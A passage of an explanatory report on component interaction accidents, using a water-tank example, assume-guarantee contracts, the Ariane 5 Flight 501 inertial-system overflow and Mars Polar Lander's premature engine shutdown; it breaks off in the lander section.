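# Accidents in which tested or verified components failed when joined together

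## What does it mean for sound parts to fail when joined?

Some engineering accidents happen even though every part of the machine did what its makers intended. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, calls these component interaction accidents to distinguish them from accidents in which something breaks. Well-documented losses that involved such interactions include the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999, the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019, and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving test car in 2018. Three space missions are related because engineers skipped a test that might have revealed the fault: the Hubble telescope, launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror; the Genesis capsule, which crashed in the Utah desert in 2004 without opening its parachutes; and Boeing's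 Starliner, which failed to reach the space station in 2019.

All of these are complicated. A water tank is enough to learn the vocabulary on.

### The tank

A pump fills a tank four metres tall. A small program, the controller, reads the water level from a sensor, starts the pump when the level drops to one metre and stops it at three. The tank is never empty in normal running, so the programmers treated a reading of zero as a sign that the sensor had failed, and made the controller respond by stopping the pump and ringing a bell. The sensor came from another firm, and its data sheet specifies that after an internal fault the output holds the last good value. This is a reasonable choice, since it prevents false alarms during brief dropouts. One night the sensor fails while the water is at two metres and the pump is running. The controller keeps receiving a reading of 2.0, so it leaves the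 pump on and the tank overflows.

Both firms had run valid tests of their own work. The programmers had fed the controller a zero on the bench, and the pump stopped. The sensor firm had cut the sensing element, and the output did not change.

The sensor and the controller are components, meaning parts that somebody specifies, builds and checks as a unit. A trained model can also be a component, as can a human operator with an assigned task, such as the watchman who listens for the bell. The interface between two components is everything that one relies on the other for. The wire and the voltage are the easy part. The interface also includes the units and range of the sensor's reading, how often it arrives, what it means, and what happens to it when the sensor fails.

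An assumption is what a component needs to be true of its neighbours and surroundings in order to work as specified. A guarantee is what the component delivers as long as its assumptions hold, and a contract is a written pair of the two. Nobody in the story wrote contracts, but they would have looked like this:

| Component | Assumption (A) | Guarantee (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Steady power; temperature between 0 and 50 °C | Reading within 5 cm of the true level; after an internal fault, the last good reading |
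| Controller | Reading within 5 cm of the true level; after an internal fault, zero | Water never rises above 3.1 metres |

The sensor's temperature range is part of its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which its makers designed and checked it.

### The rule for joining parts

In the usual formal treatment, which *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) sets out, a valid implementation of a contract satisfies "if A then G", and a valid environment for it satisfies A. Each component is part of the environment of the others. So for a system in surroundings E, two things have to hold for every component i:

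(Aᵢ ⇒ Gᵢ) and (E ∧ the guarantees of all the other components ⇒ Aᵢ)

The maker is responsible for the left half, which component tests address, and whoever joins the parts is responsible for the right half. If both halves hold throughout, then every guarantee holds, with one caveat about loops, and the only remaining check is whether the guarantees together ensure safety. Here they would, because 3.1 metres is below the rim.

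In the tank example, the pump room has steady power and stays at 20 °C, so the sensor's assumption follows from E and its guarantee holds. The controller also passes the left half, because it keeps the water under 3.1 metres when given the readings its programmers expected. The controller's assumption follows from the sensor's guarantee while the sensor is healthy. Once the sensor is dead, it delivers "the last good reading" where the controller needs "zero", so the controller's assumption no longer follows.

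*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) counts a state as satisfying a contract if the state either falls outside the assumption or meets the guarantee. The flooded pump room falls outside the controller's assumption, so the controller has met its contract despite the flood, and anyone who audits the controller alone will confirm this. Other design methods treat the assumption as an obligation on the surroundings. Under those methods, a designer who compares the two contracts will reject the pairing before buying any equipment.

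The catch about loops matters because most control systems are loops. Suppose the sensor's electronics sit at 3.5 metres and must stay dry. Then the sensor's assumption depends on the controller's guarantee, and the controller's assumption depends on the sensor's guarantee. All four conditions are true if every assumption and every guarantee is false, so the formula alone doesn't prove that the guarantees hold. Taking time into account removes the circularity. The tank starts at one metre, the reading now depends only on the level up to now, and the level a moment from now depends only on readings up to now. Each guarantee therefore establishes the next assumption for one more step in time.

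A broken step also doesn't mean an accident will happen soon. An accident requires the sensor to fail while the pump is on. If it fails while the pump is off, the pump never starts and the tank runs dry. The tank might run for ten years without an accident, which would look like good evidence for the design.

The sensor firm could fix this by making a dead sensor read zero, or the programmers could make the software assume less about the sensor, for instance by also stopping the pump when the reading has not changed during two minutes of pumping. In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007), one contract dominates another when its assumptions are weaker and its guarantees stronger. A part with a dominating contract can replace the old part without trouble. If one sensor holds its last value when it dies and another drops to zero, neither contract dominates the other, so engineers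 have to re-examine the safety argument when they swap the sensors.

Writing the contracts down would probably have saved the floor, in a case this small, but people mostly don't write them. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 research papers on machines under computer control. They report that engineers rarely specify assumptions in a precise and testable form, and that assumptions about sensing and perception are frequently underspecified. They had left out papers without obvious guarantees, so the writers they studied had good reason to list what their claims rested on. Industrial data sheets probably do no better.

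A written contract also works only if both sides interpret it the same way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for systems that mix neural networks with conventional software, warns that contracts are insufficient when the interface does not preserve the meaning they depend on. In the tank example, "zero" could mean a depth or a distress signal.

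### Breaking, deviating, combining

Water could also have reached the floor because a part broke, such as the pump's relay welding shut, or because a part violated its written specification, as it would have if the programmers had typed 30 where the specification had 3. This report is about accidents in which every part does as specified but the combination is unsafe.

Leveson defines a component failure as the component not performing its intended function, which is set by its requirements. A component that meets its requirements has therefore not failed, even if the behavior they specify is harmful in the larger system. In her example, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, but nobody would claim that the brakes failed.

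The tank accident did involve a failed sensor, but it still counts as an interaction accident because the sensor's specification covered that failure, and the sensor failed as specified. The *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas's manual for a method of hazard analysis, gives a clearer example, in which nothing was broken. A rental firm in coastal Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

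Real accidents mix these situations. The handbook also describes two aircraft batteries that malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, although the manufacturer had estimated that one cell would vent in 10 million flight hours. These were breakages, but the aircraft also had a system that cleared smoke by opening valves. The same battery fault shut down the unit that powered this system, so the safeguard lost its power in the emergency it was meant for.

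Checking parts one at a time is enough to establish some properties of the whole. For example, the weight of an assembly is the sum of the weights of its pieces. Leveson and Thomas list what this kind of reasoning requires: the components operate independently, they act the same alone as in the assembly, no feedback loops connect them, and their interactions can be examined in pairs. Weight meets these conditions, but the safety of a pump, a sensor and a controller in a loop does not, so it can't be established by checking each part separately.

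Ladkin, writing on computer-related aviation accidents, rightly objects that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how the analyst divides the system. If the sensor and the controller were sold in one box, as a "level-control unit" whose specification forbids overflow, the same flood would be a component failure. So a report that every part met its specification is informative only if readers know what the parts were and roughly how much each specification demanded. The less the specifications demand, the more accidents count as interaction failures. Leveson herself concedes the extreme case, that nothing can ever fail if there are no requirements, written or assumed.

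The idea is older than software-heavy machines. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, trace it to the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody planned and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before operators understand it. Perrow's accidents start with several failures that interact. Dulac and colleagues add that working parts can interact just as badly, and they reject his claim that such accidents are inevitable. Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also remove the hazard, loosen the links between parts, or limit the damage without predicting its cause, as ships do by carrying lifeboats. An overflow pipe at 3.5 metres would have kept the floor dry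 whatever the sensor did.

### Four meanings of "verified"

Verification means checking that something meets its specification, and people use the word for activities of very different strength.

A test shows what happened for particular inputs in a particular set-up. The controller's bench test was open-loop, meaning that the engineer chose the readings. In a closed-loop test, with real water and a real pump, the system's outputs affect its later inputs, as they do in operation. Even a closed-loop test would have missed the fault unless somebody made the sensor fail halfway through filling. An end-to-end test runs the whole assembled system through its whole task.

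Engineers qualify a part by testing it under the heat, vibration or vacuum they expect it to meet, and the result holds within those conditions. The *STPA Handbook* describes a part that was used outside them. A university in Graz has a certified flight simulator with the same rudder pedals as the certified aircraft, but the simulator's pedals keep breaking. A real aircraft pitches down slightly as it comes to a stop, and the simulator's software leaves this out. Without the cue, pilots brake longer and harder than they need to.

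Heritage is previous successful use, offered as evidence that a design will work again. It is good evidence about the old surroundings.

Proof is the strongest of the four, but it also has limits. Formal verification means a mathematical proof, usually by machine, that a model or program has a stated property under stated assumptions. According to Li and colleagues, the real system has the property if the proof holds for the model and the assumptions hold for that model and that real system together. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a compression library that AI agents wrote together with a proof, in the proof language Lean, that decompressing a compressed file under one gigabyte returns the original. The blogger had another agent test the code with malformed input in about 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the proved application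 code, which is a strong result for proof. The two bugs it found were outside what had been proved, one in a file-reading module that had no theorems and the other in Lean's runtime, the support code assumed to be correct in every Lean proof.

Most of the accidents named at the start involve the weaker senses. Ariane 5's inertial system had heritage from Ariane 4, and the Genesis designers also relied on heritage. Hubble's mirror passed its maker's main test, but the test instrument was misassembled and the mirror violated its specification. Engineers had tested Mars Polar Lander's landing software, and Boeing had tested Starliner's software in pieces. Uber's car was still in road testing. The 737 MAX had a regulator's certificate, which is a judgement on a file of tests and analyses rather than a separate kind of check. The official investigations report no formal proof of any component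 that failed, so these accidents are evidence about testing, qualification and heritage, not about formal proof.

### What an accident board can find out

After a loss, an agency or government appoints investigators. They can recover recorders and wreckage, read the specifications and code, and rerun the event on surviving hardware or a copy. Sometimes they can show that one chain of events fits all the evidence and is enough to cause the loss. When they can't reach the wreckage, as on Mars, they can identify only a probable cause.

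Investigators choose where the chain of events begins. Leveson lists reasons they stop where they do: the event is of a familiar kind, somebody can fix it, the information runs out, or going further would embarrass the organisation. Their choice can affect whether a fault gets fixed. In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, killing 264 people. Earlier incidents had prompted a modification to the type's flight control computers, but investigators had not labelled the computers a cause of those incidents, so the modification was "recommended" rather than "mandatory". The airline had put it off until the computers next needed repair.

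Investigators also know the outcome of the events they study. In experiments from 1975, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), Fischhoff found that people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely to have happened, whether or not the report was true, and were largely unaware of the influence. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. The effect is probably real, but its size in a professional inquiry is unknown. *Investigators are human too* (2025), on patient-safety investigations, found that worse outcomes led participants to assign staff more responsibility. Participants rated how avoidable the incident was at about 4 out of 5 however bad the outcome, which may reflect hindsight or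 may mean that the incidents were avoidable.

Trying harder to be objective may not reduce hindsight bias much. Booth, a safety professor who discussed the inquiry into the Buncefield fuel depot fire in England, says that people who believe they have corrected for it are mistaken.

The tank story has the same defect because it puts the two sentences that matter side by side, when the reader already knows a flood is coming. The engineer who joined the parts had the sensor's data sheet among hundreds of pages, most of which described behaviour that matched what the controller needed. Accident reports explain the assumption that turned out false but seldom give the number of others that the same people checked and got right.

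## Why did Ariane 5's flight-proven inertial system shut down?

Ariane 5, the European rocket meant to succeed Ariane 4, first flew on 4 June 1996 from Kourou in French Guiana. It carried four Cluster satellites for studying how the Sun and the Earth interact, according to the European Space Agency's first notice, *Flight 501 failure* (1996). The rocket flew normally for about half a minute, then swerved, broke up and exploded. It had two copies of the unit that measures which way the rocket is pointing, with practically the same design as one already flying on Ariane 4. Both copies stopped within about a twentieth of a second of each other, although nothing in either had broken.

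ESA and the French space agency CNES appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Searchers recovered both inertial units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and engineers read out their memories. When the engineers ran the units' software on a computer with the flight's actual trajectory, it failed in the same way. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) describes the technical chain of events as established beyond reasonable doubt.

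### What the unit was doing

The inertial reference system, or SRI from its French name, contains laser gyroscopes that sense rotation, accelerometers that sense changes in speed, and a computer that turns their signals into angles and velocities. The SRI sends these over a shared data line to the rocket's main computer, which swivels the engine nozzles to steer. The rocket has two SRIs, one active and one running as a backup. If the main computer detects that the active unit has failed, it switches to the other.

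Gyroscopes and accelerometers register only changes, so the SRI needs a starting point. An alignment function finds it before launch, using gravity to find which way is down and the Earth's rotation to find north. This takes 45 minutes or more and assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known place. The function therefore treats any motion the sensors register during alignment as sensor error.

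The alignment function kept running after lift-off because of a problem with Ariane 4's countdown. On that rocket the SRI entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and at five seconds other equipment began steps that took hours to reset. Controllers wanted to be able to halt the count between those two moments and resume without another 45-minute alignment, which could make them miss a short launch window. So the designers kept alignment running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989.

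Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The partners kept it anyway so that the two rockets would share the same software. The Board presumed they were reluctant to change software that worked. The computer scientist Gérard Berry explains in *Logiciels* (1996) that somebody had judged it simpler and safer to leave the code running than to stop it, and he does not think that judgement was necessarily foolish.

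Times in the Board's report count from H0, the start of the main engine, which is about seven and a half seconds before lift-off:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| H0 − 3 s | SRIs enter flight mode; the 50-second period begins |
| H0 + 7.5 s | Boosters ignite, rocket lifts off |
| H0 + 36.7 s | Backup SRI stops |
| About 0.05 s later | Active SRI stops |
| H0 + 39 s | Rocket breaks up |
| H0 + 47 s | Alignment would have ended |

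The rocket was about ten seconds short of the point at which the software would have ended the function by itself.

### The number that did not fit

One of the alignment results was the horizontal bias, BH, which indicates how precise the alignment is. BH depends on the horizontal velocity that the sensors measure. That velocity should be close to zero on the launch pad, but in flight the rocket's real horizontal velocity enters the calculation as if it were an error.

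The SRI calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can represent enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A transcription of the program lines appears in palm123 (2020), in *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management*, an article on a French community website. The program first divides the bias by a fixed scale factor, q, so the conversion works only if

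−32,768 ≤ BH/q ≤ 32,767

The program tests the vertical bias result first and stores the nearest limit if the number is out of range, but it converts the horizontal bias (BH) without a test. This transcription comes from a community article, which is a weak source for flight code, but it fits the Board's finding that comparable variables in the same place were protected. If the program had also capped BH, it would have stored a wrong number that nothing in the flight needed.

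On Ariane 4, BH could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times faster. The trade magazine FlightGlobal put that velocity at 60 metres per second at H0 + 30 seconds. *Ariane-5*, a review by de Dalmau and Gigou of ESA's launcher directorate, reports that the rocket was travelling at Mach 0.53 after 30 seconds of flight, slightly below the predicted 0.56 but within specification. BH would probably have overflowed on a flight exactly on plan too, perhaps slightly sooner.

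### From an overflow to a swerve

The specification for the SRI required the same response to every software exception, meaning any error that the processor detects while running a program. Even after an overflow in a number that nobody needed, the unit had to report the failure on the data line, save the circumstances in permanent memory and stop its processor. It could not restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's attitude after a shutdown is too difficult.

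Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, since the other unit is probably healthy. The Board traced the rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware faults. Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board, likewise said in an interview for Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020) that the designers had implicitly assumed that any error the system detected came from the hardware. But the two SRIs ran the same software on the same flight, so the overflow stopped both, and the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

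The active unit's last output included a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. As flight data, the pattern indicated a large deviation from course that had not occurred, so the main computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct it. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the direction of the airflow, and the air loads tore the boosters from the main stage. Their separation triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

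As with the water tank, there was a mismatch: the main computer's programmers relied on receiving attitude data, but the SRI was specified to send a failure report. Misreading that report as attitude data hastened the rocket's loss but probably did not change the outcome. The Board considered the loss inevitable once both units had stopped, and O'Halloran said the rocket would have been flying blind anyway.

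Gérard Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, argues in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the designers had assumed, without writing it down, that a failed unit sends nothing. If a failed unit can instead send arbitrary data, a computer that compares n units can outvote f faulty ones only when n > 2f. Tolerating one faulty unit therefore takes three units, and Ariane 5 had two. He concedes that a third would not have saved this flight, because it would have run the same software and shut down with the others.

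### What the partners decided

The engineers wanted the SRI's computer to use at most 80% of its capacity, and protecting every conversion against overflow would have added to the load. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found that conversions of seven variables could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, because they reasoned that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

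This was wrong for BH. The Board found that the decision-makers had not analysed or fully understood what values BH could take while alignment ran after lift-off. It found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the SRI's requirements and specification, so the unit's own documents lacked the numbers needed to check whether BH might overflow on the new rocket.

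Partners at several contractual levels also decided jointly which variables to protect. But the Board found no reference to their justification in the source code, and outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption among so much documentation.

In the interview, given 24 years after the accident, O'Halloran said that the supplier had originally included a check on BH and later removed it to reduce the processor's load. The Board's report says only that the engineers did not add one, and I trust it more because it was written within weeks of the accident. The motive is the same in both accounts. Berry points out how odd it was that the engineers may have saved processor time by leaving a check out of code they could have deleted altogether.

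None of this shows that the team was careless. O'Halloran called the code well written, and the Board praised the programme's engineering and documentation. The Board also said that the reviews successfully dealt with thousands of problems and potential failures, which gives a rough idea of how many decisions were made besides the bad one.

The Board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software". Le Lann thinks this blames the wrong people, because the range of BH depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, a matter of physics that programmers could not be expected to settle. He argues that if engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit limit, the flight would have failed in the same way and the Board would have called it a hardware design error. He mistakenly says that BH determines the nozzle commands, whereas the Board describes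 it as only an indicator of alignment precision, but his argument does not depend on that point.

He was also promoting his own method, which requires designers to prove a whole system correct on paper before anyone builds the parts. Whether such a proof would have caught the overflow is a separate question, but he seems right about where information was missing. RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a web guide to the debate, also calls his argument compelling. The Board's findings support him, because the SRI's supplier did not receive the trajectory. The supplier had followed its specification, including the requirement to stop the processor.

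### Two levels of testing, with a gap between them

The programme tested the flight control system in stages, each meant to check what the previous one could not. In the equipment-level tests, engineers rigorously tested the SRI under harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5. But they never ran it through Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory.

Testing the inertial unit under flight conditions on the ground is difficult because no bench can reproduce a rocket's acceleration. Engineers can, however, put the unit on a turntable that imitates the rocket's rotation and feed in artificial accelerometer signals. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault, whether the supplier had run it or the customer had run it at acceptance. Neither did, mainly because the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory.

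The other chance came at the Functional Simulation Facility, where engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight. They simulated the planned trajectory, flights with various things slightly wrong, and equipment failures followed by recovery. These simulations used many pieces of real equipment, but software models replaced both SRIs. The real SRI was used only in some open-loop tests, which the Board understood to be checks of wiring and basic communication, so it was never tested on the simulated trajectory.

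The original plan had been to include the real units and replace the signals from their gyroscopes and accelerometers with simulated ones. In 1992 the project reversed this, for four reasons:

- The SRIs should count as fully qualified by their equipment tests.
- The facility's electronics could not produce test signals precise enough to check the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate the SRI's failure modes only with a model.
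- The SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might reduce precision further.

The Board considered these arguments technically valid, but it saw "a definite risk" in treating the SRI as validated by its own qualification or by its use on Ariane 4, because a system test is also meant to show that the whole works for the particular task. It would have accepted less accurate signals to include the real units in the tests, since engineers could demonstrate the precision of the guidance by analysis and computer simulation. The Board also said that a simulator may replace a real part only after a careful check that earlier tests have covered everything the simulator leaves out. The equipment tests had not covered Ariane 5's trajectory, which weakened the first argument.

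The Board did not discuss a problem with the third reason. A simulated unit fails only in the ways its programmers have thought of. If they shared the belief that the SRIs would fail one at a time, from hardware faults, simulating more failures would not have tested that belief.

The Board says the simulations "could" have detected the failure if they had included the real units, which is more cautious than its statement that the equipment test "would" have done so.

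Cost may also have been a factor. *FlightGlobal* reported that the programme reused the Ariane 4 units to save money. The French community article claims that CNES turned down a full bench test priced at 800,000 francs, but it gives no source, and cost is not among the four reasons the Board lists. Le Lann put the loss at about 1.9 billion francs, or 370 million dollars, and a year's delay. If both figures are right, the test would have cost less than a two-thousandth as much as the accident.

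### Declared limits and best-effort data

Several of the Board's fourteen recommendations concern what engineers working on one component need to know about another. The Board wanted suppliers to declare every restriction on the use of equipment containing software, and thought this should be mandatory for any mission-critical device. It recommended that reviewers of the flight software identify every implicit assumption about values the equipment supplies and check it against those restrictions. It also called for trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and for complete closed-loop simulations before each mission with as much real equipment as possible.

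A declared limit would have helped only if someone had worked it out. The engineers who left BH unprotected believed it had a large margin, and they might have written only that. If they had instead stated a maximum horizontal velocity for the first 40 seconds, a trajectory engineer could have checked it in minutes, whereas nobody could check an unexplained lack of protection in the code.

Writers on the accident also disagreed about where to record such limits. In their short article *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer used the accident to argue for putting each routine's conditions into the program itself, in a language that supports them. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract: The lessons of Ariane"*, Garlington asked whether the programmers would have written the critical condition correctly, and whether the reviewers would have read the code and known enough to spot the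 violation. He found too little evidence that the method would have prevented the loss. His questions apply equally to a limit recorded in a data sheet.

The Board also recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best-effort data, so the SRI would have to keep sending its best available estimate of attitude after an error. This recommendation reflected the Board's view that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct, whereas the programme had assumed software was correct until it proved faulty. The Board wanted software errors to be confined to the task in which they occur, and functions that a flight does not need not to run.

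ESA accepted all the recommendations. In its press release, *Ariane 501* (1996), it promised that equipment makers would describe how their equipment behaves normally and when it fails, and that the system's designers would describe how the flight would use it, which together come close to a contract. According to De Dalmau and Gigou, by the end of that year engineers had switched off alignment in flight, changed the handling of exceptions so that they would not stop the processor, and equipped the simulation facility to run with a real SRI's processor. The programme also created the post of "Software Architect", because the software inside bought-in equipment had previously received less scrutiny than the hardware around it.

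If an SRI's processor did stop, the new version would freeze its output at the last valid values. The tank's sensor did the same, which caused the flood. Freezing the output is better than sending a diagnostic pattern to the steering software, but the main computer's designers have to know that the values may be old. The programme planned a complete catalogue of everything that might pass between the equipment and the main computer, and this fact belongs in it.

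The Board suspected that the same trust in software existed elsewhere in the rocket. ESA's later review of all the software found no fundamental problem, but it led to a change in the backup main computer so that its processor would no longer shut off when it detected an anomaly.

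## Why did Mars Polar Lander probably cut its engines too early?

Nobody observed the failure of Mars Polar Lander. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission and Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft, which left Earth in January 1999 and reached Mars on 3 December. Shortly before entering the atmosphere, it turned to the angle it needed for entry. This pointed its antenna away from Earth, and the signal stopped, as planned. The lander should have touched down about twelve minutes later and started transmitting 24 minutes after that, but no signal came.

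The Ariane investigators could read the memories of both inertial units, but the board that JPL appointed to investigate the loss of Mars Polar Lander had no wreckage and no data from the descent. To save money, the project had refused to pay for anything that did not directly help the spacecraft land, including a radio link during the descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) accepts this reasoning for a single project but calls it indefensible for a programme that planned more landings. A camera in orbit around Mars photographed over 300 square kilometres of the landing area, but analysts found no conclusive trace of the lander, which would have filled only one or two of nearly 150 million pixels.

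The Board considered 33 ways the mission could have failed and rated seven plausible, meaning only that it could not rule them out. It named early engine shutdown as the most probable cause and saw "little doubt" about it. In his *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the Board's chairman, Casani (2000), called the evidence compelling but stressed that no flight data corroborated it. CNN's *Mars Exploration Fast Facts* (2026) still reports only what NASA "believes" happened.

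### How the lander was meant to detect the ground

The lander was supposed to open its three legs at about 1,500 metres while hanging from its parachute, then drop free and descend on its engines. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust might tip the lander over. On uneven ground one leg lands first, so the designers let a signal from any one leg stop the engines.

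The software also had to guard against false touchdown signals. It read each sensor 100 times a second and counted a touchdown only after two consecutive positive readings. When the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, the software checked each sensor once. If a sensor already showed a touchdown, the software marked it as failed and ignored it. A touchdown signal could stop the engines only after this check.

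The Board published the logic as a flow chart. Leaving out the handling of input errors, it comes to this:

```
Every 10 milliseconds, for each leg:
  1. last = current
  2. current = the sensor's reading now
  3. indicator = FALSE              (added for the 2001 lander)
  4. if last and current are both TRUE: indicator = TRUE
  5. if indicator is TRUE, health is GOOD
     and shutdown is ENABLED: stop the engines

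Once, at 40 metres:
  a. for each leg, if last and current are both TRUE: health = FAILED
  b. shutdown = ENABLED
```

Mars Polar Lander's code did not have line 3, so line 4 could set the indicator to TRUE but nothing set it back to FALSE. Engineers on a similar lander that NASA was preparing for 2001 added the line after the fault was discovered.

This mattered because the sensors gave a brief false signal whenever the legs sprang open. The table follows one leg whose false signal lasted long enough to cover two readings:

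| Moment | Last, current | Indicator | Health | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor starts, about 12 minutes before the 40-metre point | FALSE, FALSE | FALSE | GOOD | DISABLED |
| Leg opens, first reading during the false signal | FALSE, TRUE | FALSE | GOOD | DISABLED |
| 10 milliseconds later | TRUE, TRUE | TRUE | GOOD | DISABLED |
| False signal has died away | FALSE, FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | DISABLED |
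| 40 metres, after the sensor check | FALSE, FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | ENABLED |
| Next reading | FALSE, FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | Engines stop |

According to JPL, the legs would have finished opening 4 minutes 13 seconds after the lander entered the atmosphere, and the lander would have reached an altitude of 40 metres at 5 minutes 16 seconds. The false indicator therefore stayed in memory for about a minute, through some 6,300 correct readings of "no touchdown".

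The Board defined a TRUE indicator to mean that the sensor "has been on" for two consecutive readings. This could mean that the sensor is on now or that it was on at some earlier time. Line 5 needs the first meaning, but without line 3 the indicator recorded only the second.

The check at 40 metres could not catch the old signal, because it only looked for a sensor that was still on. By then the sensor was working correctly, so the software marked it healthy and accepted the signal. If the sensor had jammed on permanently, the software would have ignored it and waited for a signal from another leg. Engineers had tested this case and the software behaved properly, which gave them some confidence in the design.

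With line 3, the indicator is TRUE only while the latest two readings are both positive. A real touchdown still registers within 20 milliseconds, well under the 50 allowed.

The software could also have rejected the signal because the lander could not yet have reached the surface. At 40 metres it was descending at about 13 metres per second. Even in free fall it would have taken more than two seconds to land, so any touchdown signal in that time had to be false. The Board said only that "a more robust logic strategy" would have improved the odds of survival.

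### How often would a false signal stick?

Engineers had opened the legs many times on a test unit and on the flight lander, and the false signals in those tests lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds cannot cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. Between those limits, it depends on when the software takes its readings.

The Board gave no odds for this middle range, but they are easy to derive. Suppose a false signal lasts T milliseconds and the first reading falls φ milliseconds after it starts, where φ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The second reading comes at φ + 10, so both readings catch the signal only if φ + 10 < T. For T between 10 and 20, the probability is therefore

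P = (T − 10) / 10

The test unit's legs had been opened so often that wear might have changed them, whereas the flight legs would be opening for only the third time when they reached Mars. So after the loss, engineers opened the 2001 lander's legs twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures:

| Test | Duration of false signal (ms) | Probability of sticking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 / 26.5 / 7.3 | 0.2 / 1 / 0 |
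| Second | 16 / 12 / 25 | 0.6 / 0.2 / 1 |

In each test, one leg was certain to set the indicator, and one leg was enough to stop the engines. The Board also wrote that the 16-millisecond signal would have caused a shutdown, though the conclusion doesn't depend on this. Based on its duration alone, the signal had only a 60% chance of doing so, so the Board either knew the timing of the readings or overstated the point.

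The average probability over these six legs is 0.5. If the three legs on a lander behave independently, the chance that at least one sets its indicator is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Six legs are a small sample, but a press report, Harwood (2000), *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures*, gives a similar count. It reports that Young, the head of an independent review team, said the sensors had tripped in four of five tests on the 2001 lander in January 2000. Young put the opening of the legs at 4.8 kilometres, three times the Board's figure, but the height makes no difference because the signal never expires.

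Any one of the three sensors could stop the engines. This protected the lander against missing a real touchdown, but by the same arithmetic, each extra sensor made a false touchdown signal more likely.

### The fall from 40 metres

Martian gravity is about three-eighths of Earth's, or 3.7 metres per second squared. With the engines off and air resistance ignored, a lander moving at 13 metres per second at a height of 40 metres hits the ground at

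v = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 21.5 metres per second

JPL gives the lander's impact speed as 22 metres per second in one place and approximately 20 in another, and the calculation supports the higher figure. The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 metres per second, so the lander would have hit the ground with about 80 times the intended energy. The Board concluded that it could not have survived.

The designers first set the enabling altitude at 12 metres, then raised it to 40. The lower setting would probably not have saved the lander, because even a fall from rest at 12 metres would have ended at about 9.4 metres per second, nearly four times the planned landing speed.

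### How sure can anyone be?

All of this shows what would have happened if the lander had reached 40 metres in working order. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), by Young's team, states that nobody can know whether the lander got as far as firing its descent engines, but that if it did, early shutdown is "almost certain". The 88% estimate is a little less confident, although the team had more tests to go on.

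The early-shutdown explanation also requires only a normal descent. Most of the other plausible causes require bad luck or an unproven weakness, such as a micrometeoroid damaging the heat shield, a landing on a steep slope, or the parachute settling over the lander, which had a probability of roughly 1% in simulations.

Two small probes called Deep Space 2 travelled with the lander and were to separate from it before entry, and they also went silent. If early engine shutdown destroyed the lander, the probes must have failed for another reason. A failure of the lander to separate from the stage that carried all three craft to Mars would explain all the losses. The Board could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the separation circuits had worked in tests before launch.

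### The sentence that was left out

In September 1996 a change document set the requirements for touchdown sensing for the whole spacecraft. Sampling was to begin before the lander entered the atmosphere to keep the processor's workload constant, because sudden changes in workload had caused trouble on earlier missions. The same requirement also forbade any "use" of the sensors' data until the lander was 12 metres above the ground. This restriction was meant to protect against failed sensors and brief false signals, but it mentioned neither.

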